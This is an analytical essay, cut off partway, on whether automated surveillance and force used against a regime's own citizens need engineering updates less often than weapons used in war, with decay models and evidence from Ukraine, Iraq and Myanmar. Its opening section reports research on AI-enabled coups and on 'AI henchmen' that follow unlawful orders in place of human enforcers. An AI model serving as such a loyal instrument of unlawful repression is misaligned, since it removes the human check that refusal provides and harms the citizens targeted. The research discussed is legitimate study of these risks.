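# Whether internal repression needs less frequent system updating than interstate war

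## The question and what decides the answer

Automated coercion is force, surveillance or censorship carried out mainly by machines and software rather than people. Examples include camera networks that recognise faces, filters that block websites across a country, and armed drones that choose their own targets. Governments use some of these systems against the armed forces of other states and some against the people they rule, most of whom are unarmed. In both cases, opponents look for ways to evade the system, and the phones, networks and weapons around it change. Unless engineers then rewrite software, retrain models or redesign hardware, the system gradually stops working.

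How often engineers have to update a system may depend a good deal on the opponent. A system for watching and dispersing unarmed citizens might run for years with no engineering work, while one for fighting another army might become outdated in months. If so, a government could fall out with its engineers, or dismiss them, and keep control at home long after it had lost the ability to fight a modern war. The answer matters to anyone who hopes that technical staff could restrain repression, as soldiers and police sometimes have.

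### From soldiers to engineers

Rulers have so far needed large numbers of people to carry out coercion, and those people can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, describes two restraints this puts on a government, both of which automation weakens. First, a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population that supplies its soldiers, police and spies, because they can overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Second, they can refuse particular orders, either as whole organisations or individually.

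People can constrain a ruler by refusing to cooperate, even if the refusal isn't dramatic. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people seize power, gave the example of Ghana in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers there took power in a coup, met discontent throughout society, and ended up handing the country back to a more democratic government. They needed other people to cooperate, and Davidson worries that a ruler with sufficiently powerful AI would not need that cooperation.

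Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the full argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce. AI well beyond what existed at the time of writing, able to surpass human experts and control robots as well as do office work, would let a leader replace those people with systems loyal to him alone. Replacing a fraction of an army might suffice, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening. They do not expect such loyalty by default. They expect pressure to make military AI follow the law, but fear that heads of state will use their authority, or a crisis, to override it. They tentatively suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a state's own citizens, which would leave any domestic uprising to human soldiers. *Law-Following AI*,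 a legal article, calls government AI agents that are not designed to obey the law "AI henchmen", and warns that they may follow unlawful orders much more readily than human employees would.

In a 2016 Duck of Minerva blog post, *autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression*, Heather Roff argued that authoritarian rulers would have strong reasons to buy autonomous weapons for use on their own people rather than against other states. She drew on work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a leader stays in office by rewarding a "winning coalition" of supporters. Unlike coalition members, weapons need no pay and cannot become dissatisfied. A reader replied with a more modest version of the argument. If riot-control robots still needed remote human operators, there would be fewer operators than there are riot police today, they would work in a few places, and they would leave digital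 records of what they did, so a few armed loyalists could manage them. The same would be mostly true of engineers, except that a regime would find them harder to replace.

Regimes have not got this far. Jie (Jason) Lian argued in the Journal of Democracy in October 2026 that seeing is not the same as enforcing, and that autocrats still rely on enforcers who can shirk, defect or disobey. A 2026 analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, attributes both China's purges of senior officers and its turn to military AI to distrust of human commanders. Yet the Chinese army's own newspaper printed 153 articles in 2025 stating outright that a human commander has the last word when forces use AI, up from 45 in 2018, according to the same analysis.

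*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that AI agents are not truly loyal, because they do not suffer from punishment as people do and have no attachment to a regime, and that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. That forecast is hard to test, but a consequence of the premise is easier to accept. If a machine has no attachments of its own, its obedience depends on what its developers put into it and on whether that still works. A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines therefore shifts some of his dependence from the soldiers to the developers.

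Engineers can refuse to build a system (leverage at build time) or refuse to maintain it once it exists (leverage at run time). *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) recounts a Cold War episode that involves both. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted an automated shield against ballistic missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel on its software and published his reasons. He thought that nobody could make the software reliable, because no realistic test was possible and the enemy could change some features of its weapons on the day of battle. He refused at build time, though on grounds of feasibility rather than conscience.

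Parnas also described how the military software of his day was made to work. Programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships to change the code, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. He wrote that only such changes in the field made software reliable. The programmers therefore had leverage at run time, because if they had stayed home, the ships would have been left with software that did not work properly.

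Workers have only fragile leverage before a system is built, because a regime needs just one willing team or foreign supplier. Once the system exists, everyone else's refusal to build it no longer matters. Workers who update the system have leverage for as long as it needs updates, unless AI systems come to write them. The strength of that leverage depends on how long the system keeps working without updates. A strike that ends before the system starts to fail does the regime little harm, and if the system can last long enough for the regime to hire and train replacements, the strikers have hardly any leverage.

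### The hypothesis and its two premises

The hypothesis is that systems for controlling a government's own unarmed population can go much longer without updates than systems for fighting a peer military, meaning the armed forces of a state with comparable engineers, money and industry. Two separate premises could support it.

The claim that internal repression needs less frequent updating rests on two premises. The first is that systems used against citizens lose their effectiveness more slowly. A peer military pays specialists to defeat the other side's equipment, and they can do it quickly, as the measured decline in the effectiveness of guided shells in Ukraine shows. Most citizens have no laboratory or budget, so they share tricks and wait for someone else to write the tools. The second premise is that repression has a larger spare margin, which is the gap between how well a system works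 now and the least its owner can accept. An army that loses a little of its edge over an equal may lose the battle, but a police force that loses a little of its edge over an unarmed crowd is still much stronger than the crowd.

The nearest published argument appears to be Lindsay's, though it concerns where AI works rather than how often engineers must update it. Lindsay argues that AI makes prediction easier, but that prediction is useful only with good data and clear judgement about what to do with it, and war tends to destroy both. He goes through eight conditions that Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell listed as favourable to machine learning, one of which is that what a model learns should not change rapidly. In war it always changes rapidly. Even on the static fronts of the First World War, both sides kept inventing, and their inventions cancelled each other out. Opponents will also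 corrupt the data that AI systems depend on and move the fighting into situations the systems were not trained for. In his view, internal security is a far better fit because the censorship and surveillance infrastructure already exists, privacy law is weak, and the people in charge agree on what they need to survive.

If Lindsay is right, a system should initially work better for internal repression than for interstate war. Whether it will also keep working longer without updates is a separate question. Stable conditions suggest that it will, but Lindsay expects armies that adopt AI to need more human tinkering, because the software is complicated and many agencies have to share it. Those reasons would also apply to an interior ministry.

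Anastasopoulos and Lian make the best case against both premises in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026). On decay, they argue that people under surveillance change their slang, routes and platforms, so a model trained on last month's behaviour is a poor guide to today's, and the regime has to keep retraining it. In November 2022, for example, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper to dissent without writing anything forbidden. The evidence consists of cases like this one, with no measured rates, so it shows that systems for internal repression also decay, but not whether they do so over weeks or years.

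Their argument about the margin seems more troublesome for the hypothesis. People who fear surveillance pretend to be loyal, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. This makes compliance figures misleading, so a regime may wrongly believe that it has a wide margin. Anastasopoulos and Lian also distinguish two uses of surveillance. AI is good at confirming the identity of someone already on file, but picking unknown dissidents out of a whole population is harder because there are so few of them. In their example, a system that is right 99 per cent of the time screens a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will find nearly all of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. So a camera network may have a wide margin when police use it to follow known activists and almost none when they use it to predict who will become one.

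### What counts as an update

A frozen system keeps running but gets no new code, models, detection rules or hardware designs. An update is any change to those things that needs engineering skill. The definition has to be fairly strict because a regime that dismisses its engineers still has clerks, technicians and policemen, who can do a good deal.

Adding a name to a watchlist, or a web address to a list of blocked sites, is data entry, and officials can achieve a lot with data entry alone. During the pandemic, an app in China gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could stop its holder from travelling. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that in 2022, when depositors in Henan province wanted to protest about a banking scandal, local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red. Using the system against this new group apparently required no new software.

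Settings are a less clear case. Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If the original engineers left a control for it, an official can lower the threshold before a tense anniversary and raise it afterwards, and the system still counts as frozen. Changing what the score measures, for instance to pick up a new kind of coded language, counts as an update.

Repair does not count as updating, because replacing a broken camera with another of the same model leaves the design unchanged. Using spare parts is also repair, unless the original parts are no longer available and the only replacement on the market needs different software. Fitting the replacement is then an engineering job. A lack of parts can therefore end a system's useful life while its opponents still cannot counter it, and a regime that cannot import parts may run out of them before its opponents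 find a countermeasure.

### How long a frozen system stays useful

A simple model brings the two premises together. Let E stand for effectiveness: the share of attempts in which the system does its job, such as shells that hit or banned messages that a filter stops. The system starts at E0 when its owner freezes it. A countermeasure is anything an opponent does that makes the system less effective, and as countermeasures and changes in technology accumulate, E falls by the same proportion in each period:

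E(t) = E0 · e^(−λt)

Here t is time and λ is the decay rate, which is easier to picture as a half-life, the time in which effectiveness falls by half. The half-life equals ln 2 / λ. The owner can accept any level down to Emin. Useful life, T, is the time until the system reaches that floor, so setting E(T) equal to Emin and solving for T gives:

T = ln(E0 / Emin) / λ

Useful life is the half-life multiplied by the number of halvings between the starting level and the floor. That number depends on the spare margin, which is the ratio E0 / Emin.

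The figures in the following table are invented only to show how the formula behaves. The wartime system starts at 0.6 and becomes useless to its owner below 0.4. The home system starts at 0.9, and its owner can tolerate anything above 0.1.

| Invented case | E0 | Emin | Half-life | Useful life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War, fast decay | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 months | 1.2 months |
| Home, equally fast decay | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 months | 6.3 months |
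| War, slow decay | 0.6 | 0.4 | 24 months | 14 months |
| Home, slow decay | 0.9 | 0.1 | 24 months | 76 months |

If both systems decay at the same rate, the home system lasts more than five times as long as the wartime system because its owner can tolerate much worse performance. If their margins are the same, slower decay makes a system last twelve times as long. The two effects multiply, so a home system with slow decay lasts about 65 times as long as a wartime system with fast decay. The hypothesis can therefore hold because of the wider margin, the slower decay, or both.

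The premises do not affect useful life equally, though. Doubling the half-life doubles useful life, while doubling the ratio of E0 to Emin adds only one half-life. For a larger margin alone to match the effect of the table's twelvefold difference in half-life, the wartime ratio of 1.5 would have to rise to about 130. The owner of a system that starts at 0.9 would then have to accept it working less than one time in a hundred, and a regime that could accept so little would hardly need the system. Useful lives of many years therefore have to come mainly from slow decay.

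The same arithmetic shows what would refute the hypothesis. With the margins in the table, the home system would have a shorter useful life than the wartime one only if it decayed more than five times as fast, with a half-life of about eleven days. If the margins really are that different, showing that citizens adapt as fast as armies do would not be enough. Showing that the margin at home is small would count against the hypothesis much more.

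The result can depend on what is measured. If a filter that stops 99 per cent of banned messages later stops 98 per cent, its success rate has barely fallen, but twice as many banned messages now get through. Which measure matters depends on whether the regime fears the volume of banned messages or the one message that brings people out into the street.

### Lopsided and even contests

The effect of the margin also appears in the contest success function, which economists use to study conflict. In its simplest form, a side with strength A facing a side with strength B wins with probability A / (A + B), its share of their total strength.

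A government that is a hundred times as strong as its opponents has a 100/101 chance of winning, or 0.990. If it stops updating its systems until its strength has halved, its chance falls to 50/51, or 0.980, a loss of one percentage point. Two equal armies each start with a chance of 0.50, and if one army's strength halves, its chance falls seventeen points to 0.33. The contrast is greater in versions of the function that give extra weight to superior strength. If strength counts as its square, the weakened army's chance falls to 0.20, while the dominant government's hardly changes.

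The dominant side's chance of winning drops below 0.9 after about three and a half halvings, and the contest becomes even after between six and seven. The first halving lowers that chance by one percentage point, the sixth by about fifteen and the seventh by about seventeen. A government that judged its frozen systems by their success rate would therefore see almost nothing wrong for most of the decline, and it might well conclude that it had been right to dismiss its engineers.

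The invented ratio of 100 to 1 can change quickly, however. An army's strength changes slowly, but the strength of an unarmed population depends on how many people take part, which can change in a week. If ten times as many people come out, the ratio falls to 10 to 1, a larger drop than if the government's own strength had halved three times. A system may therefore decay for years without consequence and then prove too weak when there is no time to update it.

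### Where the model goes wrong

Smooth decay is a simplification, because in practice countermeasures arrive in steps. When someone releases a new circumvention tool (software, such as a VPN, that lets people reach blocked parts of the internet), a filter that had worked well for a year can work badly within days. The exponential curve can still describe the average of many systems, provided that countermeasures arrive at random and each removes a similar fraction of effectiveness, but it reveals little about any single system. A single system's survival depends on how many countermeasures it can absorb. If each countermeasure halves effectiveness, the wartime system in the table falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and fails at the first one. The home system falls to 0.45, then to 0.225, then to 0.11, and fails only at the fourth. But a single countermeasure that removes nine-tenths of effectiveness would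 make either system fail immediately, so the home system's larger margin would not help.

The floor can also rise, since a regime that can accept 0.1 in a quiet year may need 0.6 during an uprising. The ratio of 0.9 to 0.6 equals that of 0.6 to 0.4, so the home system would then have the same useful life as the wartime one. Effectiveness may also drop during an uprising. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), a blog post, quotes the abstract of a study that used an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship. The more repression there had already been, the less accurate the AI censor was, because people who censor themselves leave less information in the training data. The loss of accuracy was larger in crises, when people reveal what they really think, and more data did not easily fix it.

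Another difficulty is that the model counts only the time during which opponents are actively working against the system, and this accumulates differently in the two settings. Wars are rare, and although a missile in a depot loses some of its value as the other side modernises, nobody is jamming it. People try to get around a censorship filter every day, and they can try one trick after another until something works. A regime at peace could therefore neglect its army's software for years without discovering the problem, but it would notice a neglected filter sooner. The hypothesis compares a domestic system in daily use with a weapon in an actual war, so it should not be read as a claim about calendar time in general.

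Finally, a regime can switch to other tools of repression. In Iran the government put up AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the headscarf law. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the cameras neither ended the disobedience nor kept millions of people off the streets in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. A regime can therefore outlast the usefulness of a system it owns. But a regime that falls back on gunmen depends once more on people who can refuse orders, which may be one reason to bring in foreigners, who have fewer ties to the crowd.

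## How fast armed opponents make weapons obsolete

The clearest measured example of a weapon losing its effect against a capable army comes from Ukraine, where Russian jamming defeated the American Excalibur artillery shell in 2023. This 155 mm shell steers towards its target using signals from GPS satellites. The satellites orbit about 20,200 km up, so their signals are very weak when they reach the ground. Russia's R-330Zh jammer covers the same frequencies with 10 kilowatts of power at ranges of up to 30 km, according to *Jamming JDAM*, an article from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank.

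### A shell that nobody updated

Researchers in Ukraine gathered data on nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells that crews fired from American howitzers between December 2022 and August 2023, around Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut. The New York Times described two unpublished reports on the results, and Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* gives the main figures from its story. Confirmed hits fell from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 7 per cent in July and 6 per cent in August. If the decline was exponential, then:

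half-life = 7 months × ln 2 / ln(55 / 6) ≈ 2.2 months

Daniel Patt, who used to work at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, described a much faster decline to Congress. He testified that 70 per cent of Excalibur shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 per cent did six weeks later (*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, 2024). The hit rate therefore had a half-life of about 1.7 weeks. Patt credited the numbers to Jack Watling, who studies land warfare at RUSI.

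The two half-lives differ more than fivefold, and the slower one looks more reliable. *Electronic warfare* (2023), published that August, reports that Ukrainian gunners were delighted with the shell from early in the war until March 2023. Shells then began falling out of the sky or failing to destroy their targets, and weeks went by without a successful hit. The long period of success before March is hard to reconcile with a collapse in the first six weeks of use, but Patt's figure could describe the steepest part of the fall on one stretch of the front, while averages over three fronts would fall more gradually. Russia also placed its jammers around fixed sites such as headquarters, so the hit rate must have depended partly on the target.

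The slower figure has a weakness too. The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments of the same decline and reports that they relied on people seeing where shells landed. Crews fired far fewer shells later in the period, and many landed unobserved, so the final success rate is uncertain. Even if that rate is wrong by a factor of two, the weapon still lost half its effectiveness every few months. The half-life was 3.2 months if the true rate in August was 12 per cent, and 1.7 months if it was 3 per cent.

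The shell was designed in the 1990s and hardly updated. A senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that Ukraine reported the failures to Washington and got no response. An American official replied that the Pentagon and manufacturers had sometimes provided solutions within hours or days, but gave no examples. By late 2023 the United States had stopped supplying the shell because so many missed. Most Ukrainian crews had already stopped using it, partly because each shot required time-consuming calculations and programming.

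They stopped using the guided shell long before its hit rate reached zero. The cost of a successful hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million, according to Online.UA, and at one point only one shell in nineteen hit. The $1.9 million figure matches that hit rate if a shell costs about $100,000. At that price, though, the $300,000 figure implies that one shell in three hit, so the reports may have counted hits in more than one way. An army can buy hundreds of ordinary shells for $1.9 million, so a guided shell is worth firing only while it does better than ordinary shells bought for the same money.

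### A bomb that got a patch

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, faced Russian jamming at about the same time and stayed in use. Ukraine introduced it in February 2023. Within weeks, according to The Washington Post, bombs were missing by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. The United States and the manufacturers delivered a more jam-resistant guidance system in May. Russia increased its jamming over the summer and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, but the rate was above 60 per cent for much of the year.

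Engineering work therefore appears to have kept the JDAM bomb useful, though the bomb also started with a better design. When it loses GPS, it can steer by sensors that track its own motion. RUSI gives its accuracy as within 5 metres with GPS and within 30 metres without it. American engineers had also begun adding protection against false signals in the early 2000s. Jamming made the bomb less accurate but not useless, and the lost accuracy mattered less against a large building than against a single gun.

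The Ukrainian assessments include a weapon that had hardly declined in effectiveness. Nearly 90 per cent of GBU-39s, small bombs dropped from aircraft, struck their targets. But Ukraine first received them in November 2023, and its command finished the assessments by April 2024, so Russia had had less than six months to find ways to counter them. A ground-launched version performed badly. Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked to become much less effective within a year.

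### Interceptors and the missiles they face

An air-defence system can become less effective because the incoming missiles have changed, even if the system itself has not. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for Russian ballistic missiles had fallen from 37 per cent in August to 6 per cent in September. Russia had begun using modernised Iskander-M and Kinzhal missiles that could confuse and evade Patriot, the American system Ukraine relies on to stop them. Putting those two rates into the half-life formula gives a half-life of about eleven days.

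That number is not reliable. *Mutual attacks on border energy infrastructure. Day 1322 of the war* (Wilk and Żochowski, 2025), an analysis for the Polish research centre OSW, notes that the percentages cover all the ballistic missiles in Ukrainian air force reports. Russia aims many of these at places with no Patriot battery, where the chance of interception is close to zero, so a change in targets could lower the national rate even if Patriot worked as well as before. Wilk and Żochowski still take the decline seriously, because an air force spokesman confirmed that Russia's modernised missiles and new ways of using them had made Patriot less effective. He said that the problem was not new and that countermeasures had been in development for six months. Supply was also a problem, as Ukraine sometimes ran short of the best interceptor missiles.

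RUSI's *Iskander*, by Sam Cranny-Evans and Sidharth Kaushal, uses a longer run of data and finds that interception rates began to fall around 2024. In areas with Patriot cover, the rate dropped to 15 per cent over that year. Nationally, Ukraine stopped 20 of 128 missiles from January 2025 up to the summer, 67 of 179 from June to September, and 14 of 78 in the first 24 days of October. Because the summer rate was unusually high, the fall in October looks steeper than the underlying trend.

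The results were also uneven. Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of the summer's 50 attacks, and six engagements accounted for 52 of its 67 interceptions, so one good night could greatly change a month's average. Cranny-Evans and Kaushal consider several explanations for the decline and find none proven. Russia may have fired the missiles on a steeper path, which most missiles can follow with little or no new software, or it may have improved the decoys they release. Better decoys would count as an update, but a steeper path might only require changing a setting. In that case, Russian officers could have made a very advanced air-defence system less effective without much help from engineers.

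### The drone cycle

Drones change faster than missiles, and analysts usually describe the pace in cycles, where a cycle is the time one side takes to answer the other's latest change. The length of a cycle indicates how often engineers have to respond, but not how much effectiveness a side would lose if they didn't.

Most estimates of the cycle come from people who follow the war closely. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist who surveyed both sides' technology in summer 2025, put it at two weeks to three months, according to an early 2026 article by David Axe for the think tank CEPA. The war correspondent David Kirichenko said that it typically took a few months, and at times a few weeks. Molloy interviewed 38 Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, officials, engineers and other specialists for *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army. The study describes innovation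 cycles measured in weeks. Maria Berlinska, who runs a Ukrainian drone-training project, told a conference in September 2026 that technology at the front could change within several months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*.

These answers differ partly because people count different things. A soldier who moves a drone to another radio frequency has adapted, and so has a country that replaces a whole class of drones. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) uses interviews and open sources to divide the development of front-line drones from 2022 to 2025 into eight phases, or about one every six months. It also warns that tactical lessons can become outdated within weeks, which is consistent with longer phases because each may contain many small changes. In 2023, for instance, small attack drones worked mainly on two radio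 bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, Molloy reports, they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and jamming units lacked the equipment to cover the whole range.

CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* (2026) offers firmer evidence, because it traces changes in one Russian attack drone, the Geran, from captured wreckage and other dated reports. To resist jamming, the Geran carries a satellite receiver with several antenna elements. A receiver with eight elements can cope with seven sources of interference, compared with three for a receiver with four. Russia was using a circular eight-element design by January 2025 and a sixteen-element one by March. Another sixteen-element layout appeared about three months later, and another by the end of the year. Russian factories therefore made a significant change to this component about every three months.

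The same study also covers a slower period, from February to May 2024, when Ukraine's monthly interception rate for Gerans rose from 77 to 97 per cent. The share that got through fell from 23 to 3 per cent, with a half-life of about one month. What appears to be a Russian technical report attributes this to a flaw in a new antenna design, though it is unclear whether the Geran carried that design at the time. Ukraine was also improving its defences in other ways, and the effects can't be separated.

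In 2026 the advantage in the drone war between Russia and Ukraine shifted twice. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, compared weekly numbers of long-range drones launched and shot down. By May, Ukraine's new interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones, and Russian launches then declined noticeably. Russia responded with jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the gap between launches and interceptions widened again. At the start of the summer, Ukraine was stopping only 50 to 60 per cent of the jet-powered drones, according to Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*. By early December Ukraine's general staff reported stopping 77.4 per cent, which means the share getting through had roughly halved in five or six months.

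The table puts the cases with usable figures side by side.

| Case | Change in success rate | Period | Half-life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excalibur shells, Ukrainian study | 55% to 6% | 7 months | 2.2 months |
| Excalibur shells, Patt's figure | 70% to 6% | 6 weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| Geran drones, early 2024 | 23% to 3% | 3 months | 1 month |
| Jet-powered drones, 2026 | about 45% to 23% | 5 to 6 months | 5 to 6 months |

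In all these cases, something went wrong for the weapon's owner, and people are more likely to collect figures on striking failures than on weapons that keep working. A typical weapon therefore probably lasts longer than these did. But Russia kept modifying its drones throughout, so a drone that was never updated would presumably have lost effectiveness faster than these figures suggest. Nobody seems to have measured the size of either bias.

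A comparison in Patt's testimony comes closest to isolating the engineers' contribution. Ukrainian units whose own programmers could quickly change their drones' software achieved about 50 per cent "efficiency", while units that had to wait for companies to make the changes struggled to reach 20 per cent. The testimony does not define efficiency, and units with programmers may well have been better in other respects. Even so, the second group had access to engineers, and waiting longer for them was associated with less than half the efficiency. Patt also said that a radio at the front lasts about three months before someone has to reprogram or replace it.

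Engineers also have to maintain a weapon's AI. Russian crews fit cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles, and *Ukraine's Drone War* (Kasapoğlu, 2026) reports that these changes make Ukrainian recognition models less accurate if their training data isn't updated. Ukraine therefore keeps adding new battlefield images to its datasets. Russian crews need only metal and paint to force these updates, which require labelled images and people who can retrain a model.

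An army that updates more slowly does not necessarily lose. In *Winning Time*, Oleksiy Honcharuk (2026), a former Ukrainian prime minister who advised the first commander of the country's drone forces, uses illustrative figures to compare a unit that updates every six weeks with one that updates once a year. He explains that the faster unit gets more out of each exchange, but the slower one can make up for it with mass, as Russia has. A regime that dismissed its military engineers might therefore be able to keep fighting for some time, though it would lose more and more men and equipment.

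### What aged slowly

Some weapons in Ukraine have hardly needed updating. In January 2024, when jamming was throwing its guided rockets off target, Ukraine's military command asked its allies for unguided M26 rockets. According to the Washington Post, jamming does not affect these rockets, and each one scatters small bombs over a wide area, so it can do damage even if it misses slightly. Russia has relied on even simpler ammunition. In October 2025, Ukrainian intelligence estimated that North Korea was sending Russia 200,000 to 260,000 artillery shells a month, mainly in old Soviet calibres, according to Wilk and Żochowski.

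Mines have lasted just as well. The Russian minefields that held up Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023 contained large numbers of TM-62 anti-tank mines, a Soviet design from the early 1960s. In its basic form, the mine explodes when a heavy enough vehicle presses on it. For decades, armies have had rollers, ploughs and explosive charges to clear mines, but clearing a lane under fire is still slow and dangerous.

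Mines and unguided shells stay effective for a long time because they rely on very little outside information. The guided Excalibur shell needs a satellite signal, a remotely piloted drone needs a control link, and a recognition model needs the target to look roughly as it did in the training data. An opponent can interfere with any of these from a distance, but has to dig in, disperse or destroy the gun to defeat an ordinary shell. Some drone makers have reduced this vulnerability by replacing the radio link with a long fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, although it makes the drone heavier and slower.

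A weapon can also lose importance without losing effectiveness. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that drones caused less than 10 per cent of casualties in 2022 and more than 70 per cent by 2025. A shell that hits a trench in 2026 does the same damage as it did in 2022, but artillery now causes a smaller share of casualties, and drones make it harder for gunners to survive long enough to fire. An army equipped only with weapons that stay effective would therefore still have fallen behind its opponent in this war.

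Systems that no enemy is attacking can go even longer without updates. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that part of the country's nuclear command network ran on a 1970s computer and used eight-inch floppy disks. American gunners fired Excalibur for years in Iraq and Afghanistan, against opponents who could not jam GPS on the scale that Russia could, and the weapon's age mattered little until it was used against Russian forces. Half-lives from the front should therefore be compared only with those of domestic systems that people are trying to evade.

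### Armed groups with little money

Weapons quickly lost effectiveness in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which both have engineers, factories and large military budgets. Evidence from Iraq suggests that the speed of adaptation depends only weakly on such resources. If it depended on them strongly, poor opponents should adapt much more slowly, and unarmed citizens more slowly still.

After the American invasion of 2003, Iraqi insurgents set off roadside bombs with car-alarm remotes, cordless telephones and later mobile phones. American forces fitted vehicles with jammers, so the insurgents moved to frequencies that the jammers did not cover, and then increasingly to triggers that used no radio signal, such as buried wires, pressure plates and infrared sensors like those in burglar alarms. Soldiers countered the infrared sensors by mounting a hot object on a pole in front of a vehicle,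 so that the bomb exploded too early. The bombers began aiming their charges further back to allow for the pole, and the Americans then made its length adjustable.

The insurgents did this with consumer electronics and old artillery shells. The Pentagon's organisation for defeating roadside bombs received more than $18 billion between 2006 and 2011, according to the Government Accountability Office. The jammers also needed reprogramming as the insurgents changed their devices, and in 2006 the US Navy sent electronic-warfare specialists to help army units that had few of their own. Some insurgents had outside help, however. American officials accused Iran of supplying the most lethal bombs, which could pierce heavy armour, and Hezbollah had used similar weapons in Lebanon.

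Rick Atkinson's 2007 Washington Post series *Left of Boom*, a history of the effort to stop the bombs, describes how insurgents came to need several times as many bombs to cause each American casualty as they had early in the war. They made up for this by planting far more, and incidents rose from dozens a month in mid-2003 to thousands a month by 2006. Armour and better tactics also helped reduce casualties per bomb, so the decline does not measure how well the jammers worked. There is no published half-life for a jammer in Iraq to compare with Excalibur's.

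Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for a general pattern in such contests in *Pattern in Escalations in Insurgent and Terrorist Activity*, published in Science in 2011. They used public records of coalition deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq to find the days on which insurgents killed soldiers in each province, and measured the intervals between those days. The intervals roughly followed a formula that economists use to describe how factories get faster with practice:

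τₙ = τ₁ · n^(−b)

Here τ₁ is the interval between the first two fatal days, τₙ is the nth interval, and b is the rate of escalation. If b is zero, attacks continue at a steady pace. If b is positive, each doubling of n divides the interval by 2^b. For example, if the first interval is 100 days, the sixteenth is 25 days when b is 0.5 and about six days when b is 1.

Johnson and colleagues explain the pattern as a Red Queen race, named after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Insurgents and soldiers both keep adapting, and the pace of fatal attacks depends on how far ahead the insurgents are. If the soldiers match every change, the lead does not grow and b is zero. If the lead moves up or down at random with each step, its typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps, which gives a b of 0.5. The rate of escalation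 varied widely between provinces. It tended to be faster where the first interval was longer, so the first few attacks gave some indication of the later pace.

The formula is useful here because it links adaptation to practice and has no term for money. In provinces where b was positive, poorly equipped fighters killed soldiers from the world's best-funded armed forces more and more often. But the study measured deaths rather than countermeasures, and intervals would also shorten if more insurgents joined or if the coalition sent more patrols into a province, as it did in parts of Afghanistan. The link between b and the first interval may be partly a statistical effect, since errors in the slope and starting point of a fitted line tend to be correlated. The results are consistent with quick adaptation by poor groups, but they can't show how quickly a particular jammer or vehicle became outdated.

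Myanmar is closer to the case of a regime fighting its own population. After the army seized power in February 2021 and shot protesters, some of its opponents took up arms. They had no aircraft, so they adapted commercial and agricultural drones to drop small bombs, and made some parts on 3D printers. Students and engineers who had joined the resistance did much of the work. In October 2023, less than three years after the coup, an alliance of three ethnic armed groups began a major offensive in the north-east. It used large numbers of drones against army bases and captured many of the bases within weeks.

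The army then caught up by acquiring jammers and large numbers of drones, many of them Chinese, and setting up specialised drone units. By 2025 its drones were a serious threat to the resistance, whose supply of parts had become less reliable as China tightened its controls. The resistance tried other models and ways around the jamming, but the army could buy equipment in bulk and did not have to smuggle it. The resistance had adapted first but could not keep its lead once the state was spending money on the same technology.

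In late 2024 the army also began dropping bombs from a much simpler aircraft, the paramotor, which is a paraglider with a small engine and propeller on the pilot's back. In October 2025 a paramotor attack on a gathering in Chaung-U township killed more than twenty people. Paramotors are slow and noisy, and would not survive long over the front in Ukraine. But villagers without anti-aircraft weapons had little defence against them, so the army could use a crude design with no software to update.

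The American military could similarly leave a known weakness unfixed in Iraq. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that insurgents had watched live video from Predator drones using SkyGrabber, a program that cost about $26. The video link was unencrypted, and American officials had known this since the war in Bosnia in the 1990s. But the insurgents could not shoot the drones down, and the United States had kept flying them for more than a decade without fixing the fault.

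## Force and camera surveillance against unarmed crowds

An unarmed crowd can do even less to a machine than the insurgents who watched the Predators' video. It can't jam satellite signals across a city, shoot down an aircraft or hit an armoured vehicle from a kilometre away. Police therefore still use old tools against crowds. Two American chemists first made CS, the most common tear gas, in 1928, and police have used it for more than half a century. Protesters have long known how to protect their eyes and smother the canisters, but the gas still breaks up crowds.

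A regime may also deter protest by identifying and punishing only some protesters, so a camera system that misses half the faces in a square may still be good enough. The hypothesis is therefore strongest where a system's performance declines slowly and starts well above what the regime needs.

### What a crowd can change

To stop a protest by machine, a government has to detect the gathering, identify the people in it, arrest or otherwise punish some of them, and use force if the rest do not leave.

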